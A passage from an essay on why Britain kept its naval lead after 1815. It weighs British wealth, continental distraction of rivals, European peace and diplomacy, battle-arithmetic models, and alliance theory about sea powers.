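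Still, a reserve is useful only if a government can draw on it. Paul Kennedy thinks the mid-Victorian economy was probably less ready for war than at any time since the early seventeenth century. Believers in free trade wanted low taxes and a small state, and he doubts that such a state could have fought an all-out war without great upheaval. This is a good objection to counting British factories as military strength, but a naval race required much less than all-out war. Spending an extra 1 per cent of GNP on the navy would have been unpopular, but the government would not have had to reorganise the economy to do it.

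However, Britain's spending was low partly because the continental balance of power let it keep a small army. If one state had dominated Europe, Britain would have had to fund a larger army as well as its navy from the same reserve. The 2 or 3 per cent therefore shows that Britain had money to spare under the conditions of the time, which included the European balance that the rival explanation relies on.

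### Trade, credit and seamen

Industrialisation cannot explain how Britain's naval lead began. David reports Rodger's view that Britain already had by far the largest fleet in 1815, when industrialisation had added little to its economic growth. Britain was then a "warehouse of the world rather than a workshop", and depended on trade.

Britain's trade paid for the navy that protected it, a process Boff (2024) describes as a virtuous circle in *When Britannia ceased to rule the waves*. Hubley (2025), in a review of the same book, says Rodger's main thesis is that command of the sea and a large merchant fleet were central to Britain's rise after 1815. By about 1860, more than a third of the world's merchant shipping was British. Britain handed back most of the colonies it had taken from France and the Netherlands, but kept Malta, Ceylon and the Cape of Good Hope as naval bases. Steamships depended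 on such ports for coal and repairs, so a rival without them could not easily keep a fleet in distant waters.

Credit let the government enlarge the fleet in an emergency and spread the cost over many years. Historians often describe eighteenth-century Britain as a fiscal-military state, able to raise large taxes and loans for war. According to the blog post *The Fiscal-Military State*, Rodger prefers "fiscal-naval state", because a navy needs so much capital, technical skill and administration. An army can recruit and drill a regiment in months, but a fleet needs dry docks and trained shipwrights before the war starts.

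Historians disagree about whether the Royal Navy was better run than its rivals. O'Brien and Duran (2010), in *Total Factor Productivity for the Royal Navy*, argue that it mostly just had more money. They ask how much of the navy's success from 1653 to 1805 came from something other than its larger resources. They suspect that little of it did, but accept that nobody can measure this properly, because a navy's "output" includes things like invasions that never happened.

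They compare each supposed advantage with what rivals had. British ships were not consistently better, because designs spread quickly when navies captured one another's vessels and shipwrights moved abroad for work. Copper sheathing, which kept hulls clean and ships fast, gave Britain only a temporary advantage. The navy also did not attract men by treating them well. It kept basic pay at seventeenth-century rates until the mutinies of 1797, and it filled its wartime crews largely by impressment, forcing sailors to serve.

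Britain had a very large supply of merchant sailors whom the navy could force into service. O'Brien and Duran estimate that the merchant fleet grew from 340,000 tons in 1686 to 1.2 million tons in 1790. Shipowners trained seamen at their own expense, the navy took them in wartime, and the owners hired them back afterwards. British naval spending also fell less sharply in peacetime than that of other powers, so dockyards kept their skilled workers.

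The same paper contains evidence that land warfare drew Britain's rivals away from naval spending. Between 1714 and 1800, France and Spain spent a much larger share of their revenue on their armies than on their navies, and spent less on their fleets than Britain did. If money rather than skill made the Royal Navy superior, it matters a great deal why its rivals spent less. O'Brien and Duran's argument therefore weakens the claim that British institutions were uniquely efficient, but does not settle whether British wealth or French armies produced the gap in spending.

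Rodger gives more credit to the navy's efficiency. But History Today's review of *The Price of Victory* notes that his comparisons with foreign navies almost always favour the British, and that the navy sometimes seems to have worked despite the Admiralty's schemes.

Britain's naval institutions were uneven in the 1840s. The navy cost about £7 million a year, and nearly half of its budget for 1847–48 went on wages. Greg Kennedy describes dockyards storing 60,000 loads of seasoned timber, which no private builder could afford to hold on the chance of a government contract. From 1839 the Admiralty also paid steamship companies to carry the mail, choosing ships that might be useful in war. It could watch private firms test new engines before it ordered its own. Between 1840 and 1850 the number of naval steamers rose from 45 to 85, and their total tonnage grew about eightfold.

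But only 25 of the 58 ships of the line in reserve in 1837 were ready for service, and more than a dozen were in utter disrepair. Captains complained that experienced petty officers left whenever a ship finished its service. According to an 1840 survey, the active battle fleets were almost equal in size. Britain had 19 ships of at least 72 guns, and France had 17 ships of the line, all of at least 82 guns. France was also building more ships of the line than Britain.

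Britain did not always keep a large margin at sea. Boff, drawing on Rodger, thinks Britain deterred rivals because it could mobilise faster and on a larger scale than they could. This fits the 1840s, when Britain had a small active fleet but plenty of shipyards, timber and sailors to expand it. It also makes Britain's lead harder to measure, because a French minister had to guess how many ships Britain could get to sea in a year.

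### Why a small lead can be enough

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle that helps explain why numbers might matter so much at sea. Suppose a fleet of 60 ships meets a fleet of 50, all the ships are identical, and each can fire at any enemy ship. If each ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking an opponent in the next minute, the 60 ships will sink 0.6 of a ship on average and the 50 will sink 0.5. The larger fleet sinks more ships than it loses, so its advantage grows as the battle goes on.

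Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of ships still afloat, and let *k* be the rate at which each ship sinks enemies. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*.

Multiplying the first equation by *A* and the second by *B* makes the right-hand sides equal, so *A*² − *B*² stays the same throughout the battle. This is why the result is called Lanchester's square law. Here *A*² − *B*² starts at 3,600 − 2,500 = 1,100. When the smaller fleet is gone, *B* is zero, so *A* is the square root of 1,100, or about 33.

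The side with 60 ships therefore loses 27 and destroys all 50 enemy ships. It loses 18 or 19 while sinking the first 25, but only about eight while sinking the other 25.

This makes a modest lead discouraging to challengers. A challenger that builds 50 ships against the leader's 60 has paid for a fleet five sixths as large, but would lose all of it in a fight to the finish. Its spending brings little return until it nears equality, and the leader can see the new ships being built and start more of its own. If the leader also builds faster, as British yards did in the 1880s, the challenger may decide not to begin.

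Under this law, however, the larger fleet's advantage depends on keeping its ships together. A fleet of 50 would lose to a single fleet of 60, but if the 60 are in two groups of 30 and the 50 catch them one at a time, the 50 win the first battle with 40 ships left and the second with about 26. Britain kept squadrons all over the world, so a rival with a smaller fleet might have outnumbered it locally. The same arithmetic helped Britain when its enemies were apart, so preventing French and Russian ships from joining up could be worth as much as building more ships.

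Real fleets were also never identical. At Trafalgar in 1805, 27 British ships of the line defeated 33 French and Spanish ones without losing any. Under the square law, the larger fleet would have won with 19 ships left if ships and crews had been equal. Nelson concentrated his attack on part of the enemy line, which is an advantage under the law, but his crews were also better trained. Such a one-sided result makes it hard to believe that British skill made little difference, although the larger British navy had kept French and Spanish crews blockaded in port for much of the war.

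Economists have tried to work out what this kind of advantage does to naval building in peacetime. Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017), in a preliminary draft of *Sea Power*, use a contest success function, a formula that turns the size of two forces into each side's chance of winning. If the leader has *N*₁ ships and the challenger has *N*₂, the challenger's chance is

*N*₂^θ / (*N*₁^θ + *N*₂^θ).

The exponent θ measures how decisive naval war is. When it is 1, a fleet's chance of winning equals its share of all the ships. When it is higher, the larger fleet's chance of winning is greater than its share. The three economists use the same formula for land war but assume a lower exponent, because ships in open water are easier to reach than soldiers behind rivers and hills.

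The table applies the formula to a leader with 60 ships. The values of θ are illustrative.

| Challenger's ships | Chance of winning, θ = 2 | Chance of winning, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 41.0% | 32.5% |
| 55 | 45.7% | 41.4% |

When θ is 4, five extra ships add only 0.3 percentage points to the chances of a navy with 10 ships, but almost 9 points to those of a navy with 50. More decisive warfare therefore gives a challenger that is far behind less reason to build ships, and one that is close behind more reason.

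A naval lead can discourage challengers, but only under some conditions. In the basic model of the economists Koyama, Rahman and Sng, the two sides fight only over their own trade, and their spending becomes more equal as naval war becomes more decisive, so increasing returns don't always protect the leader. The economists think this effect helps explain why rivals built more from the 1880s, as ships became costlier and more destructive. The result can reverse once the model allows for a total war in which the winner takes all the trade. If such a war is likely enough, the weaker side competes less as naval war becomes more decisive.

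Another result supports the case for British wealth more directly. The leading naval power's advantage grows when its sea trade becomes more valuable, because it has more to protect. The model holds each country's army spending fixed, so naval power can become unequal without any change on land. But the model cannot show that land rivalries in Europe were unimportant, because its states have no fixed budget to divide, and a larger army never leaves them with less money for ships.

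In the published version, Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2021) attribute the concentration of sea power to the high fixed costs of naval war and the large amount of capital it requires. A dry dock or gun foundry costs about the same whether it serves ten ships or fifty, so the largest navy pays less per ship. Their data cover more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so they do not show whether the explanation holds for the calmer decades after 1815.

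### Coalitions and the spread of industry

British wealth explains a lead over France alone more easily than a lead over several states. It had not prevented France and Spain from outnumbering the Royal Navy in 1779. Around 1860 France and Russia together were far behind Britain in industry, using less than a fifth as much modern energy. But governments could also pay for ships by taxing farmers, and the gap in naval spending was much narrower. In 1847 France spent £5 million on its navy and Britain spent £8 million, so an ally spending £3 million would have made up the difference.

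Britain could probably have afforded to compete with both France and Russia at sea. Suppose France had doubled its naval spending to £10 million and Russia had spent £5 million. Britain would have needed another £7 million to match them, which was between 0.9 and 1.4 per cent of its GNP and would have raised its total defence spending by nearly half. Parliament would have complained, but the country had paid far more in the wars against Napoleon. The case that Britain's wealth was enough is therefore strong for the middle of the century, even against two rivals, provided they did not also threaten to dominate the continent.

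The case is much weaker by 1900, because other countries had industrialised too. Paul Kennedy argues that steam power and railways helped the United States, Russia and central Europe even more than they helped Britain. Those places had coal, ore and farmland far from the sea, and moving what they produced was expensive before the railway. Industrialisation therefore reduced the advantage that small trading states with navies had enjoyed. Britain sped this up by lending money for foreign railways, harbours and factories.

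Britain also became more vulnerable as it grew richer. By the middle of the century, exports made up as much as a fifth of its national income, and it was buying more of its food abroad. The navy now had to protect the country's food supply as well as its profitable trade, so falling behind at sea would have done more harm than before.

Ships became more expensive at the same time. Boff notes that the battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 cost eight times as much as the *Warrior*, Britain's first iron-hulled ironclad, did in 1860. By 1904, Britain's financial reserve no longer seemed limitless to the people responsible for spending it. *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989), by the historian Jon Sumida, connects this pressure on the budget with the reforms of Admiral Sir John Fisher, who took charge of the navy that year and hoped that new types of ship would preserve British supremacy at a lower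 cost.

Britain's naval lead shrank as industry spread, which fits the wealth explanation well. If Britain led because it was richer, other countries' growth should have narrowed the lead whether or not their borders became safer. Rivalries on land do not by themselves predict this decline, since the great powers had at least as much reason to fear one another's armies in 1900 as in 1850.

### Telling wealth from distraction

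Rivals would have had small fleets in 1850 under either explanation, so counting ships cannot decide between them. How a rival's fleet grew is more useful evidence. If it expanded because the whole military budget had grown, while the army's share held steady, that supports the wealth explanation over the distraction one.

Why a rival gave up also matters. If a government faced little threat on land but stopped building warships after Britain had laid down two for each of its own, it probably stopped because Britain could outspend it. The French attempt to overtake Britain with ironclads after 1858 is a good case for testing this.

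The cost of Britain's responses to naval challenges is also evidence. If Britain could meet each challenge with a few million pounds and no new taxes, it had room to meet larger ones, and its rivals' spending on armies saved it money but wasn't necessary for its supremacy. If ministers were already struggling to match the fleets of rivals preoccupied with threats on land, they could hardly have matched the fleets of rivals free from those threats.

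## The case that European peace and British diplomacy protected the lead

No two great powers fought each other between 1815 and 1853, and no navy seriously contested British control of the sea routes in those years. If land wars kept Britain's rivals away from the sea, the British lead should have been in most danger during this peace. Some historians conclude instead that peace protected the lead. Others add that British diplomacy and naval force did much to keep the peace.

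### Did peace sustain British power?

The historian David Reynolds reverses the usual account of the Pax Britannica, the "British peace" that the Royal Navy supposedly imposed on the nineteenth century. In a passage that Gale quotes, he writes that "it was peace that sustained the Pax" and that Britain was "almost a free rider", meaning that it enjoyed a stable Europe while others did most of the work of keeping it stable. Gale doesn't name the book, but it is probably Reynolds's *Britannia Overruled*, a history of twentieth-century British policy that also examines the limits of British power at its Victorian peak.

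Besides allowing Britain to keep a small army, a stable Europe let it pay down a national debt that stood at about twice its yearly GDP in 1815. *Outside the walls of Europe* (1999), an article on the Pax Britannica, argues that peace in Europe let Britain put its energy into overseas expansion. But it also argues that British economic and naval superiority made France avoid open conflict, so the naval lead may have helped to keep the peace as well as benefited from it.

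This explanation is hard to reconcile with continental distraction. Peace gives France less reason to attack Britain, but it also leaves more money for French ships. Reynolds's view is right only if the weaker motive mattered more than the extra money.

The timing only partly supports this case, since peace may have helped Britain at sea but was not enough to preserve its lead. The American historian Paul Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, identifies two long periods without war between European great powers, 1815–54 and 1871–1914. Britain's lead was large for most of the first period but shrank during the second. Between 1854 and 1871 the great powers fought five wars with one another, yet Britain overcame the French challenge in ironclads during those years. Nor did peace on the continent make the British feel safe, since all three invasion scares of 1844–52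 came during the first period.

### The settlement of 1815

After 1815 the five great powers often settled serious disputes together at conferences, a practice historians call the Concert of Europe. It worked well after the Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king in 1830. The victors of 1815 had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France, so the revolt could easily have led to a war over control of the country. Instead the powers met in London, and after years of obstruction by the Dutch and the Belgians they established an independent Belgium and jointly guaranteed it.

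Many historians explain this restraint by exhaustion after the Napoleonic Wars and by fear of revolution. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, objects that earlier wars had also left statesmen desperate for peace, without producing similar restraint. The conservative mood of 1815 also broke down in the revolutions of 1848, yet those revolutions ended without a war between great powers or a change to any international boundary. Schroeder therefore looks for the cause in the arrangements of 1815.

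Under those arrangements, treaties guaranteed the existence and status of every great power, including France. Smaller states, such as Switzerland and the members of the German Confederation, separated the great powers, which made it harder for the powers to fight each other and gave them something to manage together. The powers also kept European politics largely separate from quarrels overseas.

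The separation of European from overseas questions mattered most for the navy. Britain refused to discuss maritime law at the peace table and rejected Russian or allied mediation in its war with the United States. It also would not trade colonies for French agreement to terms on the continent. The only overseas issue discussed at Vienna was the slave trade. In Schroeder's account, Europe chose to accept British naval and colonial supremacy. Later disputes between Britain and France over places such as Tahiti and Madagascar caused irritation, but they did not start wars in Europe the way colonial quarrels often had in the eighteenth century.

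Schroeder supports his contrast between the centuries with estimates of battlefield deaths. European wars killed about 1,858,000 soldiers from 1715 to 1792 and 635,000 from 1815 to 1914. After allowing for the longer second period and population growth, he puts the eighteenth-century death rate at seven or eight times that of the nineteenth. He warns that such statistics are unreliable, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

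The explanation for the peace also affects the argument about distraction. Schroeder thinks governments kept the peace more through group pressure and respect for treaties than by matching one another's power. He describes a "dual hegemony", with Britain the leading power in western Europe and Russia in the east, and considers both far less vulnerable than the other three great powers. If he is right, fear of invasion cannot easily explain why Russia kept such a large army. The historian Wolf Gruner (1992), replying to a later article by Schroeder, argues instead that the settlement was a reformed balance of power among many states, with built-in checks. In Gruner's view, the strength of neighbouring states still helped restrain France and Russia.

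### What armies cost in peacetime

While the great powers were at peace with one another, land wars could rarely have distracted them from competing with Britain at sea, although France invaded Spain in 1823 to suppress a revolution and Russia fought the Ottomans in 1828–29. Land rivalries could still have drawn money away from their navies, because armies were expensive even in peacetime.

After 1815, France, Austria and Prussia each kept roughly 200,000 men or fewer under arms and could exceed 400,000 by calling up reserves. Russia had no such reserve system and paid for more than 800,000 men even in peacetime. *Historical Forces*, a set of online notes on Bismarck's Germany, puts the Prussian army at 131,000 in 1850 and the Austrian at 434,000. Austria had just fought to suppress revolutions in its own lands, and its army had shrunk to 306,000 by 1860. Army sizes therefore depended on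 unrest at home as well as on the strength of neighbours.

French budgets show that peace saved little money. The army and navy together took 35.1 per cent of government spending from 1815 to 1869, or 33.7 per cent excluding the years of major war, according to Greenfield's *The Nineteenth-Century French State and Its Rivals* (2022). Both figures are higher than the 30.1 per cent of 1775 or the 25.1 per cent of 1788, though the nineteenth-century figures include the long conquest of Algeria.

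Greenfield's percentages don't separate the army from the navy, but a French naval programme of the early 1820s allows a rough estimate. Shipscribe's *Introduction* to the French navy of 1816–59 reports that the minister Portal planned a fleet of 40 ships of the line and 50 frigates. He calculated that France could build it in ten years on 65 million francs a year, including 6 million for the colonies. In 1820 the government could provide only 50 million.

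If the whole state budget was still about 827 million francs, as in 1814, and the armed forces took 33.7 per cent of it, they would have cost about 279 million francs. The navy and colonies received 50 million, or 18 per cent of that, which would leave about 229 million for the army. The missing 15 million would therefore have been less than 7 per cent of army spending. If costs fell in proportion to numbers, cutting about 13,000 men from an army of 200,000 could have freed that much.

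By this estimate, the continuing cost of defence on land was high enough to slow French shipbuilding, and a modest improvement in security there could have paid for Portal's whole programme. But the programme's 40 ships of the line would not have ended British superiority, since Britain still had 58 in 1835. Portal had chosen a target he thought France could afford, so the cost of the army may already have limited his ambitions. To threaten British mastery, France would have needed a much larger transfer of money from the army to the navy and a government willing to make it.

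It is also uncertain how much of its army France kept because of strong neighbours. Schroeder argues that the German Confederation never threatened France and was safer for it than a united Germany would have been. The army also fought in Spain and Algeria and was the government's last defence against revolution in Paris. France would have kept many of its soldiers for those purposes even if its neighbours had been harmless. The 33.7 per cent shows that the army remained a burden in peacetime, but only part of that burden came from the need to guard against other continental powers.

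### Managing Europe from offshore

*No More Napoleons* (2025), by the naval historian Andrew Lambert, gives Britain much more credit than Reynolds does. Lambert argues that Britain worked throughout the century to prevent any state from dominating the continent, and that for most of the period its main concern was to restrain France. He calls this policy "ordering" and "offshore balancing". Britain used diplomacy to uphold a stable settlement and, instead of keeping a large army in Europe, relied on its navy and a small expeditionary army to support allies if diplomacy failed.

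His argument centres on Antwerp. The port lies on the Scheldt, whose estuary opens onto the North Sea opposite the Thames. Napoleon had developed it as a naval base, and the British feared that a hostile power there could prepare an invasion close to London. In 1815 they had the base dismantled. The Kingdom of the Netherlands, and later a neutral Belgium, kept the port out of French hands. Britain needed fewer ships to guard its own coast as long as no strong enemy held the opposite coast.

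Lambert calls this policy the "Wellington system", a phrase the journalist Charles Repington coined in 1900. It required troops as well as ships, because Britain might have to send an army to Belgium. In Lambert's view, Wellington did not really expect a French invasion of Britain but encouraged the fear in order to get a trained militia. Goodlad (2025), reviewing *No More Napoleons*, finds this hard to reconcile with Wellington's campaign for coastal fortifications much more extensive than those Britain built in the 1860s. Wellington would have had little reason to ask for forts at home if he only wanted soldiers for Belgium.

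The navy's role was partly offensive. As France expanded the harbour at Cherbourg, on the Channel, Britain fortified the nearby island of Alderney and developed ways to attack the port. Barritt and Bosbotinis (2025), in a review also titled *No More Napoleons*, point to Lambert's discussion of "coastal defence ships", which despite their name were suited to attacking Cherbourg. The navy used the same methods against Russian bases in the Baltic during the Crimean War. A French minister planning a larger fleet therefore had to consider whether Britain could destroy it in harbour.

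Barritt and Bosbotinis also quote Lambert's description of offshore balancing as a "strategy of relative weakness, reflecting limited resources". This usefully corrects the argument from British wealth. Britain could afford to outbuild its rivals at sea, but not to also keep an army large enough to control Europe, so it needed a continent that no other power controlled.

One enthusiastic review of Lambert's *No More Napoleons* recommends it to every serving naval officer. Ian Yeates, reviewing the book in *The Northern Mariner*, also finds its argument persuasive, but he disagrees with Lambert about the years leading up to 1914. Lambert thinks British officials abandoned their traditional principles, whereas Yeates thinks their concern for Belgium was consistent with those principles. If the principles are loose enough to allow both readings, it is hard to say when Britain was following them.

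Jeremy Black is more critical, arguing in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, which reprints an article of December 2025, that Lambert exaggerates both the continuity of British policy and the importance of the Scheldt. He suspects that Lambert, a naval historian, has looked to naval affairs for the answer, and thinks the book plays down differences between governments and between moments. Lambert writes that Britain had upheld an order that kept Belgium beyond French control, but Black objects that France conquered Belgium in 1744–48. He adds that the British worried more about Dunkirk than about the Scheldt in the early eighteenth century.

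Black's complaint about the years 1871–1904 is the most relevant to the naval lead. Lambert covers 1870 to 1914 in a single chapter, which takes up 29 of the text's roughly 460 pages. Those years include the alliance of France and Russia, the formal adoption of the two-power standard and the start of the German programme. If British management of Europe protected the lead before 1870, a full account needs to explain why it protected the lead less well afterwards. Black considers the book important on the decades after 1815, especially up to the 1850s, and the evidence for Lambert's thesis is strongest for that period.

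### Naval deterrence, 1838–46

Rebecca Berens Matzke's *Deterrence through Strength* (2011) tries to show the effect of British naval power in particular crises. In a review of the book, Angus Ross (2012) notes that critics have questioned both how peaceful the Pax Britannica was and whether British strength produced the peace. Matzke answers them with three cases from 1838 to 1846, in North America, China and Syria.

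In North America, Britain and the United States disputed the borders of Maine and Oregon, and some Americans supported rebels in Canada. In *Pax Britannica*, a review of her book, McGrath (2014) describes how Britain strengthened its forces on the Great Lakes and off the Pacific coast. American leaders knew that the Royal Navy could blockade or attack their ports, and the two governments compromised. Distraction by rivals on land cannot explain American caution, since the United States had no strong neighbour apart from British Canada. But McGrath also says that neither side wanted war, so the compromise does not prove that the navy prevented one.

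Deterrence failed in China, where Britain fought the Opium War of 1839–42. Long-standing agreements with the East India Company had kept the Royal Navy out of the South China Sea, so the emperor had never seen what it could do. Nofi, in a StrategyPage *Book Review*, similarly reports Matzke's view that Chinese leaders had no sense of Britain's power. This suggests that a fleet deters only governments that know its strength, as France's certainly did.

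In Syria, the ruler of Egypt was threatening to overthrow his nominal master, the Ottoman sultan. France was sympathetic to Egypt. In 1840 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to rescue the sultan without France, and British ships helped Ottoman troops retake the coast, including the fortress of Acre. Palmerston, then foreign secretary, had boasted that France could no more think of opposing Britain in the Mediterranean "than of conquering the moon". France prepared for war and then backed down.

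McGrath accepts Matzke's conclusion that naval strength decided the outcome of the crisis. Schroeder gives more weight to the coalition. He says that the French directed their preparations against Austria and Prussia, that the preparations were largely a bluff, and that France gave way when the four powers held together. Austria and Prussia then helped France retreat with honour.

The state of the fleets favours Schroeder's version. The two active battle fleets were almost equal in 1840, so Palmerston's boast depended on reserves that Britain would have needed time to mobilise. France also faced danger on land, because a war over Syria could have brought Prussian and Austrian armies to its eastern frontier. British ships defeated the Egyptians, but British diplomacy had also ensured that France could not treat the dispute as a naval one.

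The usual criticism of Matzke is that eight years are too few to support conclusions about a century. McGrath defends her by pointing to later uses of the fleet, such as the squadron that Disraeli sent to Constantinople in 1878. Nofi raises a further difficulty in a review that describes deterrence as a matter of what did not happen. If a war never started, several things at once could have prevented it.

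### Did Britain make the continental balance?

In 1840, British policy helped create the distraction on land. If Britain regularly created the threats that occupied its rivals on land, distraction and diplomacy are not competing explanations, because diplomacy worked by causing the distraction. If the threats arose independently of British policy, Britain was simply lucky that its rivals had threatening neighbours.

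McGrath thinks British policymakers deliberately kept France dividing its attention between army and navy, but he cites no document for this, and he makes the point while urging the United States to do the same to China. The Duke of Newcastle had certainly reasoned that way in the eighteenth century. Palmerston, in a passage Gale quotes, emphasised the balance of power instead. He said Britain could not be indifferent if any state grew enough to disturb it, and that a serious threat to it might lead to war. His policy was meant to stop one state from dominating Europe, but it also left France with strong neighbours, and so with a reason to keep a large army, even if no British minister was thinking about French shipbuilding.

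Schroeder doubts that Britain did even this much. He concludes that it "did not really maintain the European balance" and endangered the peace more than once, though he thinks the way it ran its empire helped the system work. He treats the German Confederation chiefly as a way to manage the rivalry between Austria and Prussia. Neither wanted direct responsibility for defending Germany against France, and both tried to put other states between themselves and the French. Britain was one of the victors who agreed to the result, but Germany's internal disputes shaped it more than British naval interests did.

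British influence was much greater in Belgium, where the guarantee of neutrality helped Britain by denying France the port of Antwerp, which would have been valuable to a French fleet of any size. The guarantee did not distract France, because a weak, neutral neighbour gave the French no reason to keep more soldiers.

The Crimean War shows how little Britain could do to organise the continent against a rival. Palmerston wanted to reduce Russia's territory and power drastically, and Britain and France pressed Austria, Prussia and other neutral states to join the war. Only Sardinia-Piedmont, a small Italian kingdom, joined. Palmerston could not persuade his own cabinet to back his most extreme aims, and France, with Austrian help, got Britain to make peace earlier than it wanted. The war did weaken Russia, but only because Britain had the French army on its side.

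After that, Britain mostly stood aside. In *Britain as Hegemon?*, Kennedy notes that Britain played no major part in the fate of Piedmont in 1859 and watched Prussia defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Goodlad recalls that during the 1864 crisis over Schleswig-Holstein, the Prussian leader Bismarck joked that if British troops landed on the Baltic coast, he would send the police to arrest them.

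Prussia's victories did more to distract France and Russia, Britain's main naval rivals, with lasting threats on land than anything Britain had done since 1815. France now shared a much longer frontier with a stronger Germany. Russia lost the protection of a divided Germany, in which it had been able to play Austria and Prussia against each other. From 1871 both countries had a more dangerous neighbour, which Britain had neither created nor funded.

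## The case that other states had little reason to oppose a sea power

Prussia's victories distracted France and Russia, and they may also have helped Britain at sea by making it look less dangerous than Prussia. After seeing a German army outside Paris, a French minister had more to fear from a second invasion than from British warships, and he might not have wanted a great fleet even if France could have paid for one.

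Levy and Thompson (2010) argue in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that great powers often ally against a state that might conquer them, but seldom against the leading naval power, which threatens them less because it wants access to their markets more than their territory.

### Alliances on land and at sea

Political scientists call action against a stronger state "balancing." A government can balance externally, by finding allies, or internally, by building up its own forces. Levy and Thompson mainly study alliances.

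Levy and Thompson argue that governments most value control over their own territory and institutions. In an extract reprinted in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), they say that a large army is the greatest threat to both, because it can cross a frontier, occupy land and replace a government. Sea powers have smaller armies and less reason to use them against another great power, and they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. Other countries may resent the terms on which they trade with the leading sea power, but Levy and Thompson believe these countries fear invasion far more.

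The extract quotes the British writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism". He answered that marinism did not encroach on social and political freedom. Britain was at war with Germany at the time, so his account is better evidence of how the British saw themselves than of what other nations feared.

Levy and Thompson expect great powers to ally with a dominant sea power more often than against it. An ally might want help against a threatening neighbour, better access to trade, or a share of the gains from a coming war.

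To test the theory, they examined great-power alliances over five centuries. They compared how far one state dominated on land or at sea with how often other great powers allied against it and how large those alliances were. The article's abstract gives the results without figures. Coalitions against the leading power were frequent in Europe but much less frequent in what the two scholars call the global maritime system. When power at sea was more concentrated, opposing coalitions tended to be fewer and smaller, and the leading sea power tended to have more and larger alliances on its side than against it.

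The tendency of states to oppose strong armies but tolerate strong navies has limits. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers regularly allied against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leaders on land. They also doubt that the pattern would hold outside the European and global systems of the last five centuries. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, cites ancient China, where one state came to dominate the others despite having rivals on land.

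The available naval data limit what such a test can find. Crisher and Souva point out that the most commonly used dataset, which Thompson compiled with George Modelski in 1988, covers only great powers and counts only one or two types of ship in each period. It can identify which great power led at sea, but it leaves out weaker states such as China. The Royal Navy defeated China in 1842, so China had more reason than France to think of a sea power as an invader.

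### Contentment or hopelessness?

Rivals may also have stayed out of coalitions against Britain because they expected to lose. Suppose Britain has 90 ships of the line and the next three navies have 40, 30 and 20. No two can match Britain, and all three together can only equal it. Each government would risk a war for an even chance at best, and would have to trust both partners to fight. A coalition is then unlikely even if all three governments hate British supremacy.

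A coalition formed against Britain in 1779, when France needed only Spain's help to outnumber the British fleet, but none formed in the decades after 1815, when the Royal Navy was usually much harder to outnumber. Levy and Thompson's theory fits this sequence, but so does the simpler idea that states attack a leader when they see a chance of beating it.

Many alliances with Britain also had little to do with the sea. Austria, Prussia and Russia joined Britain against Napoleon because his armies had defeated them and occupied much of Europe. Their coalition supports both halves of the finding because it allied them with the leading sea power against the leading land power.

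If states sided with Britain because they feared a neighbour, continental rivalries helped Britain even when they did not reduce a rival's naval spending. France and Russia both settled their main disputes with Britain after 1900, when each had good reason to worry about Germany. Without such fears on the continent, Britain might have had fewer friends as well as faced larger fleets.

### When a navy gave offence

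A sea power could still provoke resistance by interfering with other countries' ships. In wartime the Royal Navy stopped neutral merchant vessels and seized cargoes bound for Britain's enemies. In 1780, during the American War of Independence, Russia and other Baltic states formed a League of Armed Neutrality to protect their shipping.

The league returned in 1800. Danish warships escorting convoys had fought several skirmishes with British blockading squadrons since 1798, according to an article from CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank. The British seized Danish convoys, and Denmark looked for allies. Tsar Paul of Russia, who had quarrelled with Britain over Malta, was glad to help, and Sweden and Prussia also joined. Britain bought much of the timber and hemp for its ships from the Baltic, so a hostile group of states there threatened the navy's supplies. A British fleet attacked the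 Danes at Copenhagen in April 1801. Paul had been murdered a few days earlier, and the league soon fell apart.

These states joined forces because the British navy was harming their trade, though none of them feared British rule. Yet trade is supposed to be what makes a sea power tolerable to other states. The United States declared war on Britain in 1812 partly for the same reason.

After 1815 Britain fought no great power for almost forty years, so it rarely needed to blockade Europe or search neutral ships for enemy goods. It did search ships in its campaign against the slave trade, and this caused anger. In 1841 the five great powers signed a treaty allowing one another's warships to stop suspected slavers, but opposition in the French parliament kept France from ratifying it.

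When Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854, they announced that they would not seize enemy goods on neutral ships, except contraband such as weapons. The Declaration of Paris made this a permanent rule in 1856. Britain gave up part of what its navy could do in war, which removed one of the main grievances behind the earlier leagues. Peace and restraint may therefore explain much of the tolerance that Levy and Thompson attribute to the nature of sea power.

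The Crimean War also showed that a navy could threaten a great power's territory if it had an army to carry. British and French ships landed troops in the Crimea, and the troops besieged the naval base of Sevastopol for nearly a year. The peace treaty barred Russia from keeping a battle fleet in the Black Sea. After that, Russia had good reason to fear British sea power, at least when France supplied most of the soldiers.

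### Was it the navy or the island?

David Blagden, then a doctoral student at Oxford, argued that many of the differences Levy and Thompson had found owed as much to the sea powers' geographical insularity as to their concentration on naval strength. He debated the point with them in the journal *International Security* in autumn 2011. A notice from his department, Oxford DPIR's *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*, summarises his argument.

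Being an island could have made Britain less threatening regardless of its fleet. A British army had to cross the Channel before it could attack France, and Britain could not move its frontier forward a few miles at a time, as Prussia could. Britain also needed fewer soldiers for its own defence. If Blagden is right, a neighbour would have tolerated Britain almost as readily with a modest navy as with a supreme one, and a state with both a supreme navy and a land frontier would have alarmed everyone.

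Levy and Thompson's theory partly answers this objection, because it also depends on what sea powers want. The leading sea power has usually been the leading trading economy, and it can profit from foreign markets without governing them. An island state that wanted to conquer its neighbours would not fit this description. Japan, which took Korea and invaded China, was an island with a strong navy and a large army, and its neighbours had good reason to fear it.

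The Dutch Republic is a useful test because it led at sea for much of the seventeenth century without being an island. In 1672 France and England allied against this leading sea power. England attacked by sea, and the Dutch land frontier allowed France to invade. But the other great powers did not treat the Dutch as the danger. Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor joined them against Louis XIV in 1673, and England made peace in 1674.

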